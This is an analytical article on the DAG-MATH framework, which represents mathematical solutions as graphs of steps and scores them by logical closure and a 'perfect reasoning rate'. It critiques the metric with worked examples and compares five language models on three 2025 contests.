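- The node is the conclusion, in one sentence with a single assertion.

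The name "edge" is a little confusing, because one justification can account for several arrows in the graph. The arrows come from the list of parents.

For each step, the model must write the justification and parents (the premises the step uses) before the conclusion. Facts from the problem are also steps, but they have no parents.

When Zhang and colleagues test a model, they give it four example solutions and tell it to leave out irrelevant steps and to make sure that every step except the last is used by a later step. The model can follow the second instruction properly, by omitting a stray remark, or superficially, by listing the remark as a parent of a later step.

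The framework assumes that each step is correct and leaves error detection to other tools. A step's list of parents therefore records what the step cites, but the cited material may not be enough to support it.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the format with a problem about logarithms. The task is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which only one real number x satisfies 2 log(x − 1) = log k. In DAG-MATH, the solution has nine steps:

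| Step | Conclusion | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 log(x − 1) = log k | none (given) |
| 2 | k is an integer from −300 to 300 | none (given) |
| 3 | The equation must have exactly one real solution | none (given) |
| 4 | x > 1, since log(x − 1) must exist | 1 |
| 5 | k > 0, since log k must exist | 1 |
| 6 | (x − 1)² = k | 1 |
| 7 | x = 1 + √k or x = 1 − √k | 6 |
| 8 | 1 + √k is the only admissible solution | 4, 5, 7 |
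| 9 | There are 300 valid values of k | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

Zhang and colleagues print the parents of steps 1, 4, 8 and 9. The others follow from the mathematics and from one of their sample solutions, which reaches steps 6 and 7 without steps 4 and 5. As a graph, the solution looks like this:

```
1 ─┬─> 4 ──────────┐
   ├─> 6 ──> 7 ────┼─> 8 ──┐
   └─> 5 ──┬───────┘       │
           └───────────────┼─> 9
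2 ─────────────────────────┤
3 ─────────────────────────┘
```

There are 11 arrows. At least one leaves every step before the answer, so the solution is logically closed.

Even in this short solution, annotators could disagree about the parents. Steps 6 and 7 show that any solution must be 1 + √k or 1 − √k, but not that 1 + √k satisfies the original equation. It does, because 2 log √k = log k, but this check uses step 1, so a strict annotator would add step 1 to the parents of step 8.

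The printed justification for step 9 also mistakenly cites step 2 as restricting k to the integers from 1 to 300. Step 2 allows −300 to 300, and step 5 rules out zero and the negative values. The graph is still correct because both steps are listed as parents.

### How the splitting changes the score

Suppose that, between steps 7 and 8, the solution also claims that the equation has two solutions for any k, and then ignores this false claim. Zhang and colleagues use this case to illustrate a solution that reaches the correct answer without being closed. Its closed share, the proportion of steps that a later step uses, depends on how one splits the text. Leaving out the final answer, the figures are:

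| Way of splitting | Steps | Steps with a later use | Closed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assertion per step | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| The same, but not counting the givens | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| One assertion per step, with the false claim as two linked steps | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| One paragraph each for the givens, the domain, the algebra and the final check | 4 | 4 | 100% |

In the third row, the solution contains a remark that 1 + √k and 1 − √k are different numbers, followed by the false conclusion that there are two solutions. The conclusion uses the remark, so only the conclusion counts as unused. The share rises slightly because the digression has more steps. In the last row, the false claim is in the same paragraph as step 8, which the answer uses, so the solution counts as closed.

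The number of steps a solution is split into also affects its validity score. If a judge model wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, it has an 82% chance of accepting every step of a sound solution split into 10 steps. The chance falls to 45% if the same solution is split into 40. Longer steps reduce these false alarms, but a judge may overlook an error in the middle of a long step.

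Step counts vary this much in practice. On AIME 2025, GPT-4.1's solutions averaged 17.8 steps in DAG-MATH and 40.3 in free text. Final-answer accuracy was nearly the same, at 26.5% and 25.7%. But the perfect reasoning rate, the share of solutions that are both closed and correct, was 16.8% in DAG-MATH and 10.4% in free text when GPT-4.1 recorded the premises. The number of steps may explain part of this gap, but the model wrote a new set of solutions for each format, and only the DAG-MATH instructions asked for closure.

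### The reference set

Zhang and colleagues also built 2,894 reference graphs from Omni-MATH, whose problems have difficulty ratings from 1 to 10. They used only problems rated 6 or below and built each graph in three stages, in the reverse of the order used in testing:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini received the problem with a correct solution and rewrote the solution as nodes, with one assertion per sentence. SymPy and GPT-4o checked the assertions and the answer. If anything was wrong, the researchers discarded the whole list and generated another.
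2. The same model listed the parents of each node. If the graph was not closed, the researchers had the model redo all the parents, up to five times. If that failed, they generated new nodes and tried again. After a second round of five failures, they dropped the problem. A stronger model, o3, then reviewed the dependencies.
3. A Qwen3 model wrote the justifications, using only the problem and the listed parents.

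Settling the nodes first makes them easier to check and keeps errors from spreading.

The success rate fell steadily with difficulty, from 96.0% in the easiest group (119 of 124 problems) to 76.7% in the hardest (498 of 649). The successes in the six groups add up to 2,879, 15 fewer than the stated total.

Longer solutions give the model more chances to miss a link, and the researchers allowed only a limited number of attempts, so this decline does not show that hard problems are less likely to have closed solutions. In the second stage, the researchers told the model to look for unused steps and revise the dependencies until every step was used, and they resampled or dropped any graph that still failed. The reference set therefore contains only closed solutions and cannot show how often good solutions are closed. If half of a model's correct solutions are closed, the set cannot show whether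 a careful human would do better.

The instruction may also lead a model to invent a link. Human evaluators who checked 50 random graphs found what looks like an example. They checked each graph by translating its steps into Python code using SymPy, running the code, and comparing the variables in each line with the recorded parents. In one problem, Natascha cycles three times as fast as she runs, and the code multiplies her running speed r by 3 to get her cycling speed, so the parents of that step should be the step that states the factor of 3 and the step that introduces r. The evaluators used their own judgement for steps with no equivalent in code, such as a statement of strategy.

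All 50 solutions were correct, and 49 graphs passed the dependency check. In the graph that failed, the step "Lauren makes 10 baskets" had "Lauren plays basketball with her friends" as a parent, though the calculation doesn't need it. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The check is not fully independent, because a person chooses which variables to put in each line. That person may have seen the recorded parents, since the published example lists them in a comment above each line.

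Zhang and colleagues found that harder problems gave larger and sparser graphs, and they interpret the sparseness as a sign of semi-independent lines of reasoning. They measure density as the number of arrows E divided by the most that N nodes could have:

density = 2E / (N(N − 1))

But they also report an average of about 1.3 arrows per node at every difficulty level. The density is then roughly 2.6/(N − 1), which falls from 29% at 10 nodes to 9% at 30, whatever the structure of the argument. Cutting the same solution into smaller steps could make it look sparser too.

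### Recovering premises from ordinary text

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had the solver list its premises before DAG-MATH did. In its Natural Program format, a model lists the minimal premises of each step as it writes. A model can then check the step using only those premises. Neither format helps with a solution already written as ordinary text, for which another model has to recover the links between steps.

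Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested how well models identify the earlier steps that each step uses. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any were removed. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data and disagreed with the premises in 4 of 71 cases, usually because o1-preview had listed too many.

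On MATH problems, Llama-3.1-70B found 96.8% of the reference premises (recall), but only 69.8% of the premises it listed were in the reference (precision). GPT-4o had a recall of 89.8% and a precision of 69.4%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B found only 59.7% of the reference premises.

These models listed all of a step's premises at once. The alternative is to ask about each pair of steps separately, which takes 780 questions for a 40-step solution. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, pairwise questions raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. The models often listed indirect premises, such as a premise of a premise. Pairwise questions also make it hard to find a minimal set of premises, because whether a step needs one premise depends on which others are available.

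Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, because a judge can't verify a step without all its premises, while an extra premise does little harm. For closure, both kinds of mistake matter, because a missing link can make a useful step look unused and a false link can make a stray remark look useful. Extra links to indirect premises are harmless for closure, since another step already uses those premises.

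Another approach is to record how certain each link is. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), the model lists the problem's facts separately from the steps, gives each link a confidence from 0 to 1, and omits links below 0.3. A researcher could raise this threshold to see whether the verdict on a solution depends on doubtful links.

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer et al., 2026) divides the work between two models. The solver lists what each step depends on, and a second model splits the steps into smaller facts without changing those dependencies. This preserves the argument as the solver presented it, but a fact may inherit premises that only another part of the same step needed.

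Better models will not settle every disagreement, because "uses" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) distinguishes links that a derivation requires from links that only provide helpful framing and links that mark repetition. In the logarithm problem, step 3 states what the question asks for, which could be read as a premise of the answer or as framing. If only required links count, the solution might no longer be closed.

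Even under a strict definition of what a step uses, a solution may have more than one correct graph. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, link each step to a minimal set of earlier steps, meaning that the set is enough to derive the step and nothing in it can be dropped. If a solution proves the same fact in two ways as a check, a later step can rest on either proof. A minimal set includes only one of them, so the other looks unused.

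### Abandoned attempts and long traces

Dead ends can appear in a DAG-MATH solution despite the instructions. In one AIME 2025 problem, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to find the area of a heptagon made from a triangle by removing two smaller triangles and adding their reflected copies. It calculated the areas of the copies, but then switched to coordinates and never used those areas. It also stated the order of the points on two sides of the original triangle. Later steps relied on this order when adding lengths, but did not list it among their parents. The abandoned calculation and the unrecorded premises look the same in the graph because neither has an outgoing arrow.

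Abandoned attempts are much more common in the thinking phase, and a researcher studying this exploration has to keep them. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instructs a model to preserve every repetition, check and side exploration as a separate step, without judging whether it is useful. By contrast, the DAG-MATH reference set contains only steps that lead to the answer. A closure score for a graph that preserves every step measures how much the model wandered, which is weak evidence of the quality of its finished solution.

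Long traces also make it harder to identify each step's parents. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the candidates to steps on the current line of reasoning and the ends of a few other branches. This keeps the task manageable but rules out links to the middle of an earlier branch. The method then merges each unbranched chain of steps into a single node, which again changes the number of steps.

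Lee and colleagues record more detail, classifying nodes as plans, inferences, assumptions and so on, and giving each link one of 14 labels, including one for backtracking. Annotators agreed closely on the links in 31 traces, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). But they all worked from a segmentation made by one of the researchers, so the alpha does not measure whether people would split a trace the same way.

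The automatic version is less reliable. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME 2024 problems averaged 456 nodes, which gives more than 100,000 possible pairs per trace. The best model for finding and labelling links scored 0.646 against the human annotations on F1, which combines precision and recall.

Using these automatic graphs, Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The first figure may be too high, because a single missed link can make an error look unconnected to the answer. The broad result is still plausible, since a model that backtracks stops using its mistaken steps.

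All these methods recover the dependencies between steps that the text presents, which may differ from those the model relied on as it wrote. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict which statements in a known proof are connected, and recovered much of the structure from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues measured how much hiding one step changed the model's predictions for a later one. These measurements predicted the links in the text little better than always choosing the nearest earlier steps.

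## Computing logical closure

Once each step of a solution has a list of parents, a program can test logical closure from these lists alone. It collects every step number that appears in any of the lists. If a step before the final answer is missing from the collection, no later step uses it, and the solution is not logically closed.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the test, call the property logical closeness. They present the combination of logical closeness and a correct final answer as a formal definition of a model's mathematical reasoning ability. That is a strong claim to base on a pattern of arrows, and a few small examples show which parts of it are justified.

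### The definition

The out-degree of a step v, written deg(v), is the number of later steps that list v as a parent. A solution is logically closed if

deg(v) ≥ 1 for every step v except the final answer.

The paper's formula omits the exception for final nodes and requires every node to have an outgoing arrow. No solution could satisfy this, because nothing comes after the last step. The sentence after the formula clarifies that final nodes need no outgoing arrows.

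In a closed solution, every step contributes to the answer, either directly or through other steps. Each arrow runs from a step to a later step that uses it, so a path that follows the arrows from any step must eventually end. It can end only at the answer, because every other step has an outgoing arrow.

In a solution that is not closed, a step can have an outgoing arrow and still contribute nothing to the answer. For example, in a digression of several linked steps, only the last one counts as unused. A stricter measure would trace the arrows backwards from the answer and count only the steps it reaches as used. The two measures always agree on whether a solution is fully closed, but when it is not, they can give quite different shares of used steps.

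Logical closure is easy to confuse with deductive closure, an established idea in logic. A set of statements is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from it. No written solution is deductively closed, because infinitely many statements follow from a single fact. If x = 3, for example, then x < 4, x < 5 and so on. Adding such a consequence to a solution brings it nearer to deductive closure, but breaks its logical closure if the consequence is never used. An unused consequence doesn't make a valid solution invalid, since a valid argument in ordinary mathematics stays valid when a premise is added.

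### From one solution to a score

The perfect reasoning rate, or PRR, is the share of all sampled solutions that are both closed and correct in their final answer. For n solutions, let c be 1 if a solution is closed and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

PRR = mean of c × a over the n solutions.

With several problems, Zhang and colleagues average within each problem and then across problems. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, to show that the number of problems needed for an estimate within ε of the true rate grows as 1/ε². By that bound, 738 problems are enough to come within five percentage points with 95% confidence, while the 30 problems of one year's AIME guarantee an estimate only within about 25 points. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible spread. Still,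 more solutions to the same 30 problems cannot show how a model would do on other problems.

PRR is an all-or-nothing measure, so it excludes a correct 40-step solution whether it contains one stray remark or 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a relaxed version, which counts a correct solution if its closed share s is at least a chosen threshold t between 0 and 1. The resulting rate equals Pass@1 at t = 0, where every correct solution counts, and PRR at t = 1, where only fully closed ones do. The rate never rises as t increases, and the area under its curve serves as an overall score.

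The area has a simple formula. A correct solution with a closed share of 0.8 counts at every threshold up to 0.8 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.8/n to the area. A solution with a wrong answer contributes nothing. Adding up the contributions gives

area = mean of a × s over the n solutions.

Since s is at most 1, the area cannot exceed Pass@1. It equals Pass@1 multiplied by the average closed share of the correct solutions, so if models have similar closed shares, ranking them by area gives much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The paper calls the area AUC, for "area under the curve", but 0.5 does not mean chance here, as it does for the classifier score usually called AUC.

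For a worked example, take a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and one side of length 4. Its area is 24. Here are four invented solutions:

- A states the perimeter and the side, halves the perimeter to get 10, subtracts 4 to get the other side, 6, and multiplies to get 24.
- B is the same, but remarks before giving the answer that the diagonal is √52.
- C states the perimeter and the side and adds them to get 24.
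- D states the perimeter and the side, subtracts to get 16 for the other side, and multiplies to get 64.

| Solution | Steps before the answer | Steps with a later use | Closed share | Correct answer | Closed and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | no | no |

Pass@1 is 3/4 and PRR is 2/4. The closure rate is 3/4 among all solutions and 2/3 among those with correct answers. The curve stays at 0.75 up to t = 0.8 and then drops to 0.5, so the area under it is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The formula gives the same result, (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.7.

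A mathematician would accept solutions A and B, while PRR counts A and C, so both methods give a rate of one half. Solution C adds two lengths and treats the sum as an area, which is as invalid as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. PRR can therefore match the human acceptance rate even when the two methods accept different solutions.

### Two chains of steps

Zhang and colleagues use a toy model to show how far PRR can fall below accuracy. Two chains of L steps share the same starting fact as their first step, and one leads to the correct answer and the other to a wrong one. At each turn, the model writes the next step of either chain with equal probability, and it stops when it completes one of them.

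By symmetry, the answer is correct half the time, whatever the length of the chains. A correct solution is closed only if it contains no step from the wrong chain, because the last such step would have no later use. The model must therefore choose the correct chain at all L − 1 turns, and

PRR = (1/2)^(L−1).

For L = 5 this is 1/16, and for L = 10 it is 1/512. Accuracy stays at 1/2 throughout.

The area score falls much less. With L = 5, a correct solution has four steps before the answer plus up to three from the wrong chain:

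| Steps from the wrong chain | Probability | Closed share | Share that leads to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 5/32 | 6/7 | 4/7 |

Multiplying each probability by the closed share and adding the products gives an area of about 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.5. The closed share rises as the detour gets longer. Counting only the steps that lead to the answer would lower the area to about 0.36.

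PRR falls so steeply because the model chooses between the chains again at each step. Suppose it instead picks one chain at random at the start and stays on it. It is still right half the time, and its choice is no better informed. But every solution is now closed, so PRR is 1/2, eight times as high as before for L = 5. In this setting, a model gets a higher PRR by staying on one chain, even if it picked that chain at random.

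### The heptagon solution

The AIME 2025 solution with the abandoned area calculation is a detailed example of unused steps. In triangle ABC, points D and E lie on side AB with AD = 4, DE = 16 and EB = 8. Points F and G lie on side AC with AF = 13, FG = 52 and GC = 26. Reflecting D through F gives the point M, and reflecting G through E gives the point N. Quadrilateral DEGF has area 288. The problem asks for the area of heptagon AFNBCEM, which is 588.

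Gemini-2.5-Flash reached this answer in 4 of 32 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues analyse one of the four. Of that attempt's 33 steps, the first 19 mostly restate the problem and add up lengths. Steps 20 to 23 compare triangles that share the angle at A and find that ABC has area 588. Steps 24 to 30 calculate the areas of two small triangles, ADF and BEG, and of their reflected copies, AFM and BEN. Step 31 switches to coordinates, and step 32 applies the shoelace formula, which gives the area of a polygon from the coordinates of its corners.

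Eight of the 32 steps before the answer have no later use, so the closed share is 75%:

| Unused steps | Content | Why nothing cites them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | The order of the points on AB and on AC | Later steps rely on the order to add lengths, but do not list it |
| 6 and 13 | DB = 24 and FC = 78 | The solution never needs these lengths |
| 16 and 18 | What the two reflections imply | Other steps state the same facts |
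| 26 and 30 | The reflected triangles have areas 12 and 120 | The model changed its method |

None of the eight statements is false. Steps 1 and 8 are necessary, so the error is in the list of parents. Zhang and colleagues observe that models tend to cite steps that supply numbers and overlook qualitative facts such as the order of points. Steps 6, 13, 16 and 18 are unnecessary, but a contest grader would not deduct marks for them. Steps 26 and 30 are left over from the abandoned method and make the solution untidy but not wrong.

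That method takes up more than two steps. Judging by their content, steps 24, 25, 27, 28 and 29 serve only to produce steps 26 and 30, yet all five count as used. Without them, 19 of the 32 steps (59%) lead to the answer.

The mathematics is more doubtful in step 31, which places A at (0, 0), B at (28, 0) and C at (0, 42). This makes AC equal to 42, although step 14 had correctly found it to be 91. The area still comes out right because sliding C parallel to AB preserves areas, midpoints and ratios along the sides. A solver could choose the simpler coordinates deliberately and give this justification, but the published summary of the step doesn't include it. The closure test does not flag step 31, because step 32 uses it.

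The abandoned method has a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model could have finished by removing ADF and BEG from triangle ABC and adding AFM and BEN. Each added triangle has the same area as the one it replaces, so the total would still be 588. But this exchange does not produce the heptagon. The parts of ABC outside the heptagon have areas 20 and 320, whereas ADF and BEG have areas 12 and 120. The total is right because the parts of the heptagon outside ABC also have areas 20 and 320.

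This balance depends on E and G lying the same fraction of the way along their sides from A, which the exchange of triangles never uses. The worked solution in *2025 AIME I Problem 2*, from the online mathematics class provider LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, places both points 5/7 of the way along. It then applies the shoelace formula with vectors, and every term cancels except the area of ABC. If E lay a fraction e of the way along AB and G a fraction g along AC, the same calculation would give (1 + g − e) times the area of ABC. With g = 4/7 and e = 5/7, for instance, the heptagon would have 6/7 of the triangle's area, but exchanging triangles would still give the full area.

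If the model had finished with the exchange, it would have used steps 26 and 30. The closed share would have risen to 25 of 31 steps, or 81%, although the argument would have been weaker.

Two of the other three correct solutions relied entirely on the exchange. They were not closed either, because they did not cite facts such as the order of the points, but these omissions don't show whether their area argument was sound. The last correct solution had 121 steps. It abandoned a trigonometric approach after about 20 steps, then tried and discarded several ways of cutting up the heptagon. It also found that the points divide both sides in the ratio 1:4:2, which makes the exchange work here, but it used this fact to find the area of ABC.

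### Changes that leave a solution closed

The heptagon solution shows that a doubtful step can pass the test if something cites it. One can also remove most of the reasoning from a solution without affecting closure.

In the extreme case, a solution contains only an answer, and it is closed because it has no earlier steps that could go unused. Its closed share is 0/0, so a program needs a special rule for it. If a model writes only answers, its PRR equals its Pass@1.

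Skipping a step does not break closure either. If someone deletes a step from a closed solution and links its parents directly to the steps that used it, every remaining step still has a later use, so the solution stays closed. Repeated deletions reduce solution A for the rectangle to "the perimeter is 20 and one side is 4, so the area is 24". A reader can easily fill that gap, but in an olympiad proof the deleted step could be the central lemma.

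Adding arrows can also close a graph, because any graph is closed if its last step cites every earlier step. If step 33 of the heptagon solution had listed the eight unused steps as parents, the solution's closed share would have been 100%. The DAG-MATH instructions discourage this by asking for a minimal set of parents, but the closure test does not check whether the set is minimal.

These cases contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that under-reasoning (omitting necessary steps) and over-reasoning (including irrelevant ones) both lead to a low PRR. Irrelevant steps do lower PRR if nothing cites them, but omitting necessary steps lowers it only if the omission also leads to a wrong answer or leaves another step unused.

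### Inference and search

According to Zhang and colleagues, closure helps to show whether a model engages in "genuine logical inference rather than merely searching among possible solutions". Some of the closed solutions so far, such as solution C and the bare answer, contain little or no inference. Other solutions fail the closure check for reasons unrelated to search. Solution B fails because of one harmless remark, and two of the heptagon solutions fail because they omit some citations, although they keep to a single method.

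A model can also try ten approaches in its thinking phase and write up only the one that worked, and the finished solution can still be perfectly closed. A high PRR may therefore reflect good editing after a long search. Zhang and colleagues accept this, since they judge only the solution shown to the user.

Some searches are valid proofs. Suppose the problem is to find every positive integer n below 5 with n² + n = 12. Trying each value gives 2, 6, 12 and 20, so the only solution is n = 3. The three failed trials are needed to show that there are no other solutions. A solution containing these trials is closed if it lists all four as parents of the answer, but not if it lists only the successful one.

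A narrower claim still holds: when a model abandons a method partway through its written solution, it usually leaves at least one step unused, as with steps 26 and 30. Unused steps are therefore a reasonable place to look for signs of search. Someone still has to read them, because the closed share does not distinguish an abandoned method from an uncited fact.

### An olympiad example

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to proofs using the 2025 IMO problem about an infinite sequence in which each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. Because the sequence is infinite, every term must have at least three proper divisors. The task is to find every possible first term.

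Some numbers stay constant, such as 78, whose three largest proper divisors, 39, 26 and 13, add up to 78. Others change before becoming constant, such as 72, which is followed by 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. A number divisible by 12 but not by 5 is followed by 13/12 of itself, so it loses two factors of 2 and one factor of 3. If N = 2^p · 3^q · m, where neither 2 nor 3 divides m, then N is a possible first term exactly when p is odd, q is at least (p + 1)/2, and 5 does not divide N.

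A complete proof has two halves. One shows that all these numbers work, and the other shows that every other starting value eventually produces a term with too few divisors. Zhang and colleagues name three ways in which a proof can fail the closure test even though much of it is correct. Applying their definition gives a different result for two of them:

| Incomplete proof | Closed | Correct answer | Counts as perfect reasoning |
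|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers that stay constant and gives those as the answer | yes | no | no |
| Proves that the numbers in the correct set work, then states the set as the full answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Proves both halves but cites only one of them for the answer | no | yes | no |

In the first proof, every lemma supports the wrong answer, so only the answer check rejects it. The second is the most troubling because it still counts towards PRR with half of its argument missing. The missing lemmas are not nodes in its graph, so closure cannot flag them as unused. Closure rejects only the third proof, which contains all the mathematics but omits one citation.

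The claim makes more sense within the theoretical model behind the paper, where each problem has a full graph of possible steps and a language model can write a step only after writing all of its parents in that graph. The correct answer then cannot appear until both halves of the proof are in place. Under this rule, a solution contains every step its answer depends on, and closure also requires that it contain no other steps. But when Zhang and colleagues score an actual solution, they use the parents that the language model listed, and the language model can state a conclusion too early. Comparing the solution with a reference graph could reveal the missing lemmas, but the PRR calculation doesn't include this comparison.

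### Leaving errors to other tools

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models miscalculate and misread problems, but they give two reasons for assuming that each step is correct. Other tools, such as process reward models and SymPy, can detect errors in individual steps automatically. They also argue that as models improve, the main difficulty in complex problems lies more in the overall structure of the argument than in single steps.

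Separating the two kinds of check is reasonable as long as someone applies both to the same solutions. PRR covers only closure and the answer, but Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between Pass@1 and PRR as the difference between finding the correct answer and producing "a perfectly valid derivation". Closure alone cannot establish that a derivation is valid.

Human grading gives some support to the argument about structure. Guo and colleagues classed about a third of flawed olympiad solutions as guesses, and in many of these the individual calculations may well be right. However, the structural fault in a guess is that it has too few steps, whereas closure penalises a solution for having too many.

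A strict check of each step against its listed parents would catch most of the examples above. It would reject solution C, because an area is not a perimeter plus a side, and the half-finished olympiad proof, because the full answer does not follow from a lemma that covers only one direction. If every step follows from its parents and accepted mathematics, the answer is proved, whether or not the solution is closed.

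The arrows still help us decide which steps to check. Tracing them back from the answer identifies the steps it depends on. In the heptagon solution, this leaves 19 steps and the answer to check instead of all 33. An error in any other step would be a false statement in the text but would not undermine the answer, provided the list of parents is complete.

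## Comparing models by closure on AIME, BRUMO and HMMT

Zhang and colleagues used PRR to compare five language models on three contests from 2025. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the correct answer about twice as often as GPT-4.1, yet their PRRs were almost equal, at 17.0% and 16.8%. They infer that search raises a model's accuracy, while the ability to reason perfectly is much the same in all five models. Solution length could also explain much of the data, since a model that writes longer solutions has more chances to leave a step unused.

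### The experiment

The five models were Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (Qwen3-30B). None of them had a thinking phase in the main experiment, so any approach a model tried out in writing was part of the solution that the researchers scored.

The prompt contained the DAG-MATH instructions and four worked examples from the reference set. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem, or 960 for the 30 AIME problems. Each model also listed the parents of its own steps, so its score depends on what it reported.

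### Accuracy and PRR

All figures in this table are percentages of the sampled solutions:

| Model | AIME Pass@1 | AIME PRR | BRUMO Pass@1 | BRUMO PRR | HMMT Pass@1 | HMMT PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.4 | 17.0 | 63.4 | 20.7 | 38.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 37.4 | 15.9 | 43.2 | 17.8 | 28.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 22.8 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.5 | 20.9 | 34.4 | 24.6 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
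| Qwen3-30B | 43.1 | 15.8 | 46.8 | 21.8 | 27.3 | 5.6 |

PRR varies much less between models than Pass@1 does. On AIME, the standard deviation across the five models is 10.3 percentage points for Pass@1 and 2.1 for PRR, and the pattern is the same on the other two contests. PRRs are lower than Pass@1 scores, but even relative to their averages they vary less than half as much.

The two measures also rank the models differently. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest Pass@1 on all three contests, but ranks second in PRR on AIME and fourth on the other two. GPT-4.1-mini ranks fourth in Pass@1 on all three, but has the highest PRR on AIME and BRUMO and is 0.1 points below the highest on HMMT.

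Dividing PRR by Pass@1 gives the closure rate among solutions with correct answers:

| Model | AIME | BRUMO | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 43% | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 68% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69% | 72% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37% | 47% | 21% |

PRR is the product of this closure rate and Pass@1. The five models have similar PRRs because the more accurate ones have lower closure rates, which roughly offset their higher Pass@1. Interpreting the similar PRRs requires knowing why the closure rates differ so much.

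### The effect of length

A long solution is less likely to be closed than a short one, because every step before the answer needs a later use. If each of these steps has the same chance u of going unused, independently of the others, a solution with N steps is closed with probability

(1 − u)^(N−1).

Correct AIME solutions average 30.2 steps for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 15.9 for GPT-4.1. With u set to 3.4% for both models, the formula predicts closure rates of 36% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 60% for GPT-4.1. The actual rates are 32% and 63%, so length alone could account for most of the difference between the two models.

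It does not work as well for the others. This table applies the same 3.4% to all five models on AIME. The predictions are a rough calculation from the published average lengths and do not appear in the paper:

| Model | Steps per correct solution | Predicted closure rate | Actual closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.2 | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 21.5 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9 | 60% | 63% |
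| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.9 | 56% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.9 | 54% | 37% |

Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-mini write correct solutions of nearly the same length, but GPT-4.1-mini's are closed almost twice as often. To match the actual closure rates, u would have to be about 2.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.5% for Qwen3-30B. The same two models also have the lowest and highest values of u on BRUMO and HMMT, so the models seem to differ in a way that length cannot explain. They may differ in how much irrelevant material they write or in how carefully they list premises.

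The calculation has weaknesses. It uses average lengths, and if lengths vary, the same u gives a somewhat higher closure rate, because short solutions gain more than long ones lose. Unused steps also tend to come in groups, since a model that skips one citation may skip similar ones. Length partly reflects detours, because an abandoned method adds steps. A model's solutions could be long because it explores, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or because it breaks its arithmetic into smaller pieces.

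### Size and branching

Zhang and colleagues also compared the graphs of wrong, correct and perfect solutions, where a perfect solution is both correct and closed. On AIME, the perfect solutions were the smallest for every model and the wrong ones were the largest. The table also gives the average out-degree of the most-used step in each solution:

| Model | Steps: wrong | Steps: correct | Steps: perfect | Uses of top step: wrong | Uses: correct | Uses: perfect |
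|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.6 | 30.2 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 40.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.4 | 18.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The maximum number of parents per step changed much less, with averages between 2.5 and 4.6. The researchers conclude from this that models fail through speculative branching, and that each model has a level of difficulty beyond which it can no longer keep its graphs compact.

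But the three groups contain different problems. A model gets more wrong answers on hard problems, which need longer solutions anyway, and any one step has more chances to be useful in a longer solution. Comparing wrong and correct solutions to the same problem would separate the effect of difficulty from that of branching.

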